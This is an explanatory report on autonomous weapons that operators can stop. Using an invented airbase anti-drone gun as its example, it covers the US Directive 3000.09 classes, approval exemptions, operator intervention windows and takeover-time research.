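# Autonomous weapons with a human operator who can intervene: testing, approval and handover failures

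## What an operator-supervised weapon is and what has to be judged

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it, while a trained operator watches and can stop an attack. Armed forces have had such weapons since the 1980s, mostly to shoot down aircraft and missiles that arrive too fast, or too many at once, for people to handle one by one. Airfields, convoys and infantry units now face the same problem from cheap attack drones. Software that recognises objects in camera images also lets manufacturers automate guns and small munitions that a soldier used to aim.

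Anyone who approves such a weapon has to know how the machine behaves and whether the operator can stop it in practice. A stop button does little good if the operator notices the problem too late or the link to the weapon has dropped.

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Those terms may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still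 the one to use.

### One engagement, from detection to impact

An imaginary airbase has bought a gun to shoot down small attack drones. All figures given for the base and the gun are also invented. The gun stands on a powered turret beside the runway, with its own radar and camera. One operator sits in a shelter a kilometre away and sees a map, the camera picture and a list of the objects the system is following, all sent over a radio link. Once the operator activates the gun, it fires at any object in its assigned sector of sky that its software classifies as a hostile drone, unless the operator presses a veto button first. The operator can also stop all firing or steer the turret by hand. The base's own helicopters and inspection drones fly in the same sky, so a mistaken classification could kill a friendly crew.

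Now a drone approaches at 50 metres a second, and the system begins what militaries call the kill chain, or the detect-to-engage sequence. At 4,000 metres the radar detects the drone, and the software joins successive radar echoes into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. The camera turns to the object, and the software compares the picture with the types of object it has learned. At 2,500 metres, 30 seconds after detection, the software classifies the object as a hostile drone, selects it as a target and gives it a place in the firing order. It then works out where the drone will be when the rounds reach it. At 1,500 metres, another 20 seconds on, the gun fires, and the rounds take about three seconds to arrive. The system checks whether the drone is still flying and, if so, fires again.

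The operator can act at several points in this sequence, some much more useful than others. Much of the control comes before any drone appears, when the operator or a commander sets the sector, the hours and the kinds of target allowed. During the first 30 seconds the operator can correct the system's picture, for instance by marking a track as one of the base's own helicopters. The operator can then veto the attack in the 20 seconds between classification and firing. After that the operator can cut a burst short, forbid a second one or take over the turret, but cannot call back rounds already in the air. By contrast, the operator of a guided munition with a working data link may be able to abort the attack until shortly before impact.

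The airbase gun resembles some real weapons. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a turret that detects and tracks drones and aims a gun at them, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The defence publisher Janes lists four versions, from a 7.62 mm machine gun up to a 30 mm cannon. According to The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, the range is up to 1,500 metres, depending on the gun. The same article says the turret has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but an operator authorises every engagement. The airbase gun does not wait for authorisation.

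### Who selects the target

The American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the technology's sophistication does not affect the category.

A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean something like one particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target in this sense.

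An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. In the operator-supervised subset, operators can step in and end an engagement, including when the weapon has malfunctioned, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase sets a time limit, so a veto that reaches the airbase gun when the helicopter is already falling would not meet the definition. The directive has no separate name for autonomous weapons that give operators no such way to intervene. People usually call them "fully autonomous", though "unsupervised" is plainer.

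*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also distinguishes the classes by the order of target selection and activation. A person picks the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, while an autonomous weapon picks its own target after a person activates it.

| Class | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Usual label | Example |
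|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No attack on anything the operator has not selected | In the loop | Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | On the loop | Air defence system in automatic mode |
| Unsupervised autonomous | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, and the operator had no means to stop it | Out of the loop | Harpy drone hunting for radar transmitters |

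The labels in the fourth column are inexact because sources define them differently. The Congressional Research Service applies "in the loop" to all semi-autonomous weapons, including homing missiles. CNAS reserves it for a weapon that carries out one step and then waits for a person before starting the next. A simple heat-seeking missile is "in the loop" under the Congressional Research Service's definition but not under CNAS's, because nobody can intervene after launch.

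Officials also get this wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Analysts corrected him in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The policy has never required a person in the loop, or even on it. It does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that senior officials give some weapons an extra approval. So if a salesman said the airbase gun had a "human in the loop", most listeners would think it holds its fire until the operator agrees. Asking what the weapon does when the operator does nothing is more useful.

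### What is in service in 2026

Air defence is the oldest and best-established case. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Aegis combat system for ships date from the 1980s and remain in service. According to CNAS, both have automatic modes meant for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators, and both let operators take back control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

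Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target, are harder to classify. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target. If he was right, users operate a weapon capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous one. Only software settings and standing orders would then keep it semi-autonomous, so an evaluator would want to know who can change those settings.

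Some drones can finish an attack after losing their link to the operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could pursue a target the operator had already selected even without a connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight path and rank targets after the signal dropped. Both count as semi-autonomous because a person had made the selection. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are now routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper.

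Sources disagree about whether anyone regularly uses an unsupervised attack drone, and the outside evidence does not settle the question. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but some pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not forbid such weapons and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has any. Congress has required a yearly report on their approval and deployment through 2029.

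TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reported that the Marine Corps bought Bullfrog under a prototype contract, so the weapon is not yet at that stage.

### Three ways control changes hands

A handover is any transfer of control between machine and operator, and sometimes the machine starts it. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. The airbase gun might prompt its operator for input when a drone it is tracking drifts towards the edge of its sector, or when the classifier cannot clearly distinguish a drone from a large bird. By then the decision has become hard, much of the time for making it has gone, and the operator may have been watching a different track.

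An operator may also step in unprompted, which requires noticing that something is wrong while the display indicates that all is well. What they can then do varies widely. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the lawyer Elliot Winter draws on a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University for a range that runs from cancelling, suspending or modifying an attack to direct control of the weapon "at all times". In an April 2026 summary, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons called for timely deactivation. An operator who can only deactivate a weapon cannot call off one attack and let the others continue. If the only control on the airbase gun were an off switch, an operator who wanted to spare one helicopter in the middle of a raid would have to leave the base undefended, and might well hesitate.

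The remaining kind of handover happens without anyone deciding on it, when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link between operator and weapon. CSIS explains that most drones depend on a continuous link and fall or drift off course without it. That weakness is a large part of why armies want autonomy. A munition that carries on towards a target the operator picked before the link was lost is still semi-autonomous, but one that searches for a new target has become an unsupervised weapon, however it was formally classified. The 2012 version of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon that lost communications from selecting and engaging targets its operator had not already chosen. CNAS quotes the core of that rule. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies the same limit.

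If its radio is jammed, the airbase gun can either stop firing, which lets an attacker disarm the base with a jammer, or keep firing with nobody able to veto. The people who write the specification have to choose in advance. A sturdier link is not always the solution. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small munition that would have searched about 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it for fear of unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects nobody meant to hit. A data link could have let an operator supervise the search, but according to CNAS it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

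### Tests, certificates and approvals

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. American practice divides it into developmental testing, which engineers use to find faults while they can still fix them, and operational testing, in which ordinary trained users operate the system under realistic conditions. In 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps described an operational test of a new loitering munition that ran from mission planning through target acquisition and positive identification to a simulated engagement. The programme office concluded that the hardware, the software and the Marines were ready. The test covered the right range of tasks, but the office that reached this conclusion is in charge of the weapon, and it relied on simulated engagements.

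Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended use. For example, the specification for the airbase gun might forbid firing into the corridor where helicopters land. Engineers verify this rule by showing that the gun never fires there, and validate it by finding out whether pilots keep to the corridor. If pilots leave it to take a shortcut in bad weather, a gun that meets its specification can still shoot down a helicopter.

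Every test result also depends on the conditions of the test. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A thousand successful trials against the drones in the specification are evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence of how the weapon would perform against a drone with an unfamiliar outline, at dusk, behind a flock of gulls.

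Certification is a formal statement, by someone with the authority to make it, that a particular requirement has been met. Approval is a decision to develop, field or use the weapon, and whoever makes it accepts the remaining risk. The two are easily confused, and a reader told that a weapon "is certified" needs to know for what, by whom and for which conditions.

No single certificate covers everything. Under the directive, testers carry out verification, validation and trials, while the Pentagon's research chief oversees standards for safety certification. The military service that owns the weapon certifies that its operators are properly trained. Lawyers review whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. Some autonomous weapons need the senior approval in addition to all of these, though certain defensive weapons are exempt from it. Even a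 sound legal review of the airbase gun does not measure how fast its operator reacts, and a valid training certificate is not evidence of how well the classifier works. There is pressure to complete these steps faster, particularly for weapons of this sort. The memo described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) is aimed at the Pentagon's long approval processes for counter-drone weapons.

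### The machine, the operator and the two together

Evaluators have to judge some things about the machine alone, such as whether the airbase gun detects drones in time, tells them from helicopters, stays within its sector and stops when the operator presses the button. They also have to judge whether the operator understands what the gun can and cannot do, reads the display correctly and knows when to veto.

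Good answers to both sets of questions do not guarantee a safe weapon. The chance that the gun fires on a friendly aircraft is the chance that the machine misclassifies it, multiplied by the chance that the operator misses the mistake *given that the machine has made it*. Suppose the machine misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 100, and the operator, tested separately on clear pictures, catches nine mistakes in ten. Multiplying gives one wrongful engagement per 1,000 friendly aircraft. But the machine probably makes its mistakes in fog or glare, and the operator sees the same poor picture. If the operator catches only two in ten of those mistakes, the figure rises to eight per 1,000, which neither separate test would have revealed. The operator also has less time for each decision when several targets arrive together. If ten drones share a 20-second veto window, the operator has two seconds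 for each.

The directive supports judging the operator and weapon together. Its definition of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, degraded communications, software faults and enemy deception. If an operator misses a bad target because the display was confusing, the weapon system has failed, and the developer cannot dismiss this as the operator's failure alone. Never engaging does not minimise failure under this definition either. If a gun's operator vetoes every engagement, the drone hits the base and the weapon system has failed.

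Legislators have so far found it easier to write rules for the machine than for its operator. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026 would require that operators can supervise these weapons, with a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and adequate monitoring data. An inspector could confirm most of that by examining the equipment. The draft would also put testing criteria into law, including performance in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts. To find out whether a tired operator with ten tracks on the screen would pick out the one that is a helicopter, an evaluator has to put operators in front of the working system and cause it to make mistakes.

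## Working out the weapon's class and which approvals it needs

An evaluator first has to work out the weapon's class, because that determines who must approve the weapon. Every American weapon needs approval through the ordinary acquisition process. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three top defence officials must agree before formal development begins and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If someone at a lower level classes a weapon as exempt, the senior officials may never hear of it.

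Few weapons seem to have reached the Pentagon's review for autonomous weapons. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The outlet inferred that either no weapon had features that trigger the review or officials had waived it for any that did. When campaigners asked about past reviews in January 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on specific weapons.

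### The flow chart in Directive 3000.09

The directive covers armed systems and guided munitions that can select targets, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines. A mine that selects its own targets therefore needs no senior review under the directive, even if its sensors are sophisticated.

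The Department of Defense provides a one-page flow chart for everything else. Its wording is looser in places than the policy text, so the four questions below follow the policy where the two differ.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel, in local defence of an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks?
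3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to materiel?

If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary approval process. If every answer is no, it goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse, the military may not develop or field it.

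The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons without any mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous for this purpose, even if its crews nearly always use the semi-autonomous one. The exemption is hard to apply because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it *can* do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the military *intends* it to do. The Altius arguably meets both definitions, since it can work alone but its operators reportedly approve each target. A cautious evaluator would treat a working autonomous mode as an intended one unless the manufacturer has removed or locked it.

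Calling the weapon a prototype does not avoid the review, because the directive counts any move into operational use as fielding, including through a prototyping programme. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said the policy does not cover laboratory work or field experiments.

The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A legislator or inspector who doubts a classification should ask for that record first. If the military service or agency concerned asks, a working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the review.

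### What the defensive exemptions cover

The exemption for local defence matters most for operator-supervised weapons because it covers the automatic modes of systems such as Patriot and Aegis. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator who can intervene and stop an engagement, and it must target equipment, not people. It must be defending a place with personnel or a platform with people on board, and its purpose must be to intercept an attack that is either time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences.

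The directive's glossary does not define "local defense", "time-critical" or "saturation". A drone that reaches a base 80 seconds after detection is easy to call time-critical. But a drone that hovers over the runway and films it is not attacking anything, so the exemption arguably does not cover a weapon meant to shoot it down automatically. Vincent reported a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, and some of the flights raised fears of foreign surveillance.

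The term "materiel" can also mislead, because a weapon that may attack only materiel can still kill people. An enemy tank is equipment, but it usually has a crew inside, as Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out to Breaking Defense when the 2023 text appeared.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. It allowed a defensive weapon to be located away from the installation it protects and to operate over a network. It also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for its own protection. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without ever having undergone senior review. In enemy territory, he argued, almost any weapon could count as "defending" the machine that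 carries it. The operator must still be able to intervene, but Kallenborn is right that this exemption gives an evaluator few criteria for testing a claim of self-defence.

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require an operator to supervise the weapon. A device that stalls vehicle engines with microwaves might qualify.

### Three weapons classified

The airbase gun picks its own targets and its operator can veto an attack, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Nobody has approved it before. It defends an installation with personnel and is meant to target drones, and an attacking drone would reach it within 80 seconds of detection. It therefore qualifies for the local-defence exemption and needs no senior review.

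That answer depends on how the gun behaves when an enemy jams its radio link. Breaking Defense read the 2023 text as allowing a networked weapon to keep firing after the network fails, even with no supervisor on site. That seems to conflict with the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that the operator can intervene even when the weapon system has failed, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. A gun that keeps firing when nobody can intervene probably does not meet the definition and so would not qualify for the exemption. A gun that stops firing when the link drops avoids this problem.

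An exempt gun still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary route. But Vincent reported that under the Pentagon's November 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. An official who wants another month of trials for the airbase gun would have to explain the delay, but nobody has to file a similar report for approving a weapon too soon.

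Suppose the army wants a loitering munition that circles over an area ten kilometres on each side and dives on any missile launcher of a certain model. Its operator watches the video and can abort the dive until just before impact. The operator chooses the area and the launcher model, but the munition selects the individual target, so it is autonomous. The abort command makes it operator-supervised. It isn't defending anything and its warhead is lethal, so none of the exemptions applies and it needs both senior approvals.

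The same munition could count as semi-autonomous if the operator sent it after one particular formation. The directive allows munitions that lock on to a target after launch, provided that tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view, but it sets no limit on time or distance. In Just Security, Noah Tan described a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Tan found it unclear whether the drones could still search for those tanks under the operator's original decision. Over that much ground, the drones would probably be selecting the tanks themselves.

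A drone operator marks a truck on the screen, the link drops, and the drone follows the truck and hits it. The drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target. If it has no autonomous mode, it needs no senior review.

An evaluator would still want to know what the drone does when it loses sight of the truck. Say the truck drives under some trees and a similar one comes out on the other side. If the software is built to find the original truck and confuses the two, the weapon has failed, but its class has not changed. If the software is built to attack the next suitable truck, the drone is selecting targets, which makes it autonomous. A video of the attack would look the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to see the design documents and the code.

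### An override does not exempt a weapon

The hunting munition needs senior review because it chooses its own target, even though its operator can call off the attack almost to the end. A person chose the target for the drone with the lost link, so that drone does not need senior review, although nobody can stop it in its final seconds. An override helps a weapon qualify for the exemptions for local defence and for uncrewed vehicles, but the weapon must also meet their other conditions.

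The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service, however, writes that the directive contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones. Someone who had read only that summary might wrongly conclude that adding a stop button takes a weapon out of the autonomous class and so out of senior review.

Officials still repeat the mistake that Colonel Pelini made in 2021. In the June 2026 NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop".

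### How a weapon changes class

Some changes move a weapon into another class. Others keep it in the same class but disqualify it from an exemption, which is easier to miss.

| Change | Class afterwards | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The link-loss drone gets a mode that picks a new truck when it loses the first | Autonomous, previously semi-autonomous | Yes |
| The hunting munition loses its search mode and can attack only vehicles an operator has marked | Semi-autonomous, previously operator-supervised | No |
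| The airbase gun gets a mode that waits for approval but keeps its old mode | Operator-supervised, as before | No, it still qualifies as local defence |
| The airbase gun may also fire at people who climb the fence | Operator-supervised, as before | Yes, people are not materiel |
| The airbase gun rides on an uncrewed supply vehicle and shoots at drones attacking it | Operator-supervised, as before | No, the exemption for uncrewed vehicles applies |
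| Troops take the airbase gun forward to ambush enemy supply drones | Operator-supervised, as before | Yes, this is no longer defence |

The airbase gun needs no engineering changes to be used in the ambush, so a commander in the field may be the one who decides to use it that way. Under the directive, the commanders of US forces in each region must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. An evaluator could help them by writing the limits of the exemption into the operating manual, such as "drones approaching the base" and "never people".

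A weapon can also change roles during a mission. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) discuss an autonomous drone that carries missiles but takes off only to look for the enemy. When it finds enemy forces, its overseers switch it to a mode in which it can also strike. Lundgren and Wood use this case to argue against definitions based on a flight's purpose, since the same drone would become an autonomous weapon mid-flight. The American definition of an autonomous weapon mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what the weapon can do once activated, but the exemptions still have it because they depend on how the military intends to use the weapon.

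Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell which class a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer, STM, says an operator carries out the entire strike. According to Just Security, some analysts called it fully autonomous because forces in Libya had used it against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, which STM disputes. The missing data link does not settle its class, because the drone was semi-autonomous if an operator had marked each target before the link was lost.

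### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

The White House's June 2026 order to update the directive started an argument over whether the existing definitions still fit. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want them to cover command software explicitly. This software combines reports from many sensors and assigns targets to weapons, and the two analysts expect that it will soon do so without a person in the loop. If a program picks the target and a drone only flies to it, the important decision happens in the program. They would therefore treat any "agent" as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or software that directs munitions.

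Suppose the airbase buys a program that chooses which drones to attack and orders five guns to fire. Under the directive's current text, the program and the guns together are an autonomous weapon, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person has selected the target. An evaluator can use this definition to answer a salesman who might argue that the program is not a weapon and that the guns only follow instructions. NATO's definition of a weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote, also includes all the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient.

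The CSIS proposal would make more difference for software that many units share. Nobody buys that software as part of one weapon, so no weapon programme has an obvious duty to submit it for review. But Bondar and Mande would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might cover a program that only ranks surveillance photographs for an analyst. The senior reviewers would then have less time for weapons such as the hunting munition.

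Tan's article in Just Security argues for a narrower update. He would keep the existing classes and have the Pentagon explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and how the definitions apply to current systems. He also wants the update to cover AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation. He accepts that networks of connected weapons are hard to fit into definitions built around a single weapon, so he and CSIS disagree more about the remedy than the problem. Horowitz, whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the current version was drafted to adapt to new technology. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, was more concerned that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing.

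For the three weapons above, Tan's changes would help more. The hunting munition is hard to classify because it is unclear how specific the operator's choice must be, and the CSIS definition does not address that. Neither proposal fully settles how to classify a weapon when software lists 40 targets and a person approves them all within a minute. If that approval counts as selecting the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law. That would make these unclear terms harder to change.

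### British and Chinese categories

Britain used to define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The airbase gun follows fixed rules about sectors and targets, so it would not have counted as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood argue that the definition seems designed to let Britain say it had no such weapons. Doctrine from 2022 softened the definition but repeated the assurance for armed autonomous aircraft.

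The main British rules now apply to AI as a whole. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on how it may develop and use AI. AGORA's database entry, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, lists the directive's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

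The two countries therefore classify weapons differently. If the link-loss drone uses AI to recognise its truck, it comes under JSP 936, but in America it would not need senior review. An older gun that fires automatically on simple radar rules may contain no AI and so fall outside JSP 936, but it would count as autonomous under the American directive. An evaluator working with both countries has to record both which functions use AI and who selects the target.

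China's category is narrower still. In a 2018 position paper for the UN expert group on these weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that may exceed human expectations. A working override would keep both the airbase gun and the hunting munition out of this category, which it does not do under American policy.

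The philosophers Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group has since agreed on its own definition. It resembles the American one but covers only weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because when a gun shoots down a drone, the debris can kill someone on the ground. If such deaths count, the airbase gun could be a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN group's definition, an exempt defensive system under American rules and not an autonomous weapon under China's definition.

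## Setting out when and how the operator must be able to intervene

If a specification requires only that "the operator can intervene", almost any weapon with an off switch will pass. Directive 3000.09 also requires that the operator be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the Department of Defense sets no figure for either the time or the damage, so the people who specify each weapon have to supply both.

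The people writing the requirement can start from the intervention window, the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the last moment when it can still prevent harm. The operator and the machine must together complete the intervention within that window, which an evaluator can test with a stopwatch.

### A time budget for the airbase gun

Suppose the airbase gun's classifier cannot determine whether an approaching object is a drone or a large bird. When the object is 1,500 metres out, the gun prompts the operator and holds its fire until the operator answers. The object is a drone flying at 50 metres a second towards a parked aircraft, so the operator has 30 seconds to answer.

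| Step | The step ends when | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator looks at the right track | 4 |
| Understanding | The operator recognises the object as a drone | 8 |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to attack it | 3 |
| Commanding | The operator has selected the track and pressed the button | 2 |
| Link delay | The picture and the command have both crossed the radio link | 1 |
| Machine response | The turret has aimed and the rounds have arrived | 5 |
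| Total | | 23 |

The gun destroys the drone about 350 metres out, with seven seconds to spare. If the drone flies at 100 metres a second, the window shrinks to 15 seconds, eight fewer than the operator needs, and the drone hits the aircraft before the operator has pressed anything.

By the same calculation, an object flying at 100 metres a second covers 2,300 metres during the 23 seconds of work, so the gun would have to prompt the operator when the object is at least that far away. An earlier prompt helps only if the camera can show a picture clear enough to use at that distance. With the prompt at 1,500 metres, the operator can deal with objects flying at up to about 65 metres a second. The specification should state that limit, and a commander should decide before activation what the gun does about anything faster.

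A veto has a different window, which closes when the gun fires because nobody can call back the rounds. Suppose the software classifies one of the base's helicopters as a hostile drone at 2,500 metres, and the gun will fire at 1,500. If the helicopter approaches at 50 metres a second, the operator has 20 seconds. The veto takes about 17 seconds, since it needs only one button and no aiming, so the operator has about three seconds to spare. At 75 metres a second, the window is about 13 seconds and the veto comes too late.

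Even the 17 seconds is optimistic, because it includes four seconds for noticing a prompt. When the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it gives no prompt, so the operator has to spot the mistake unaided. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, makes that harder.

Evaluators can time most of these steps directly. The system's logs record the prompt, the button press and the shot, and an eye tracker shows when the operator looked at the track. Nobody can observe when understanding ends and deciding begins, so evaluators usually have to give those two steps a single combined time.

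A wartime case gives a rough idea of that figure. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, quotes an account of an American aircrew steering a guided weapon by its camera towards a suspected Serbian radar in April 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer abandoned the attack and steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew needed about nine seconds to understand and decide, and they were already watching the only relevant picture. This is a single case, in which the intervention succeeded, but it suggests that 11 seconds for the airbase operator is not overly generous.

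### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured handovers much more often in cars than in weapons. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then alert the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond. It counts the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

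One analysis cited in the review found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four car manufacturers reported a separate set of 1,143 takeovers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues see the gap as a warning that simulators and real cars can give quite different results. The drivers may also have differed, since the manufacturers probably used trained testers who were watching the road.

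Traffic is one of the 23 factors that the review identifies as affecting takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The type of alert also matters. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, drivers talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 2.11 seconds to respond to a visual alert with a sound. The evidence on age is mixed, with older drivers slower in one experiment and no slower in another.

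People also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. Wu and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to respond when they had three seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. The airbase operator might therefore take less than 23 seconds when facing the faster drone. But the review also links tight time limits to overreaction and poor control, so an evaluator should not assume that a hurried decision is as good as an unhurried one.

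Drivers have only begun to regain control when they touch the wheel. The studies in the review recommend giving them 5 to 15 seconds in total. Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from those recommendations and found an average difference of six seconds. This figure is rough because the studies judged success in different ways, but a weapon specification that allowed only for the operator's first button press would probably leave out most of the time needed.

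I would not expect the seconds themselves to carry over to weapons.

A driver looks straight at the road, has years of practice and mostly needs to brake or steer. The airbase operator has to identify a small object through a camera, pick out the right track on a crowded screen and decide whether to use force. But many of the drivers were reading or watching videos when the alert came, while the operator is supposed to be watching already. The more general findings are more likely to apply to the operator. Response times vary widely, busy scenes slow people down, and an alert that combines sound and vision works better than a visual one alone.

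### Why the average is the wrong figure to specify

Typically, most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few are very slow. Liang and colleagues warn that a time limit based on the average puts those slower drivers in danger.

Suppose evaluators run 100 trials of the airbase gun's prompt with the drone at 50 metres a second. The whole intervention takes 20 seconds in 80 trials and 35 seconds in the other 20. The average is 23 seconds, which is within the 30-second window, but the drone still hits the base in the 20 slower trials.

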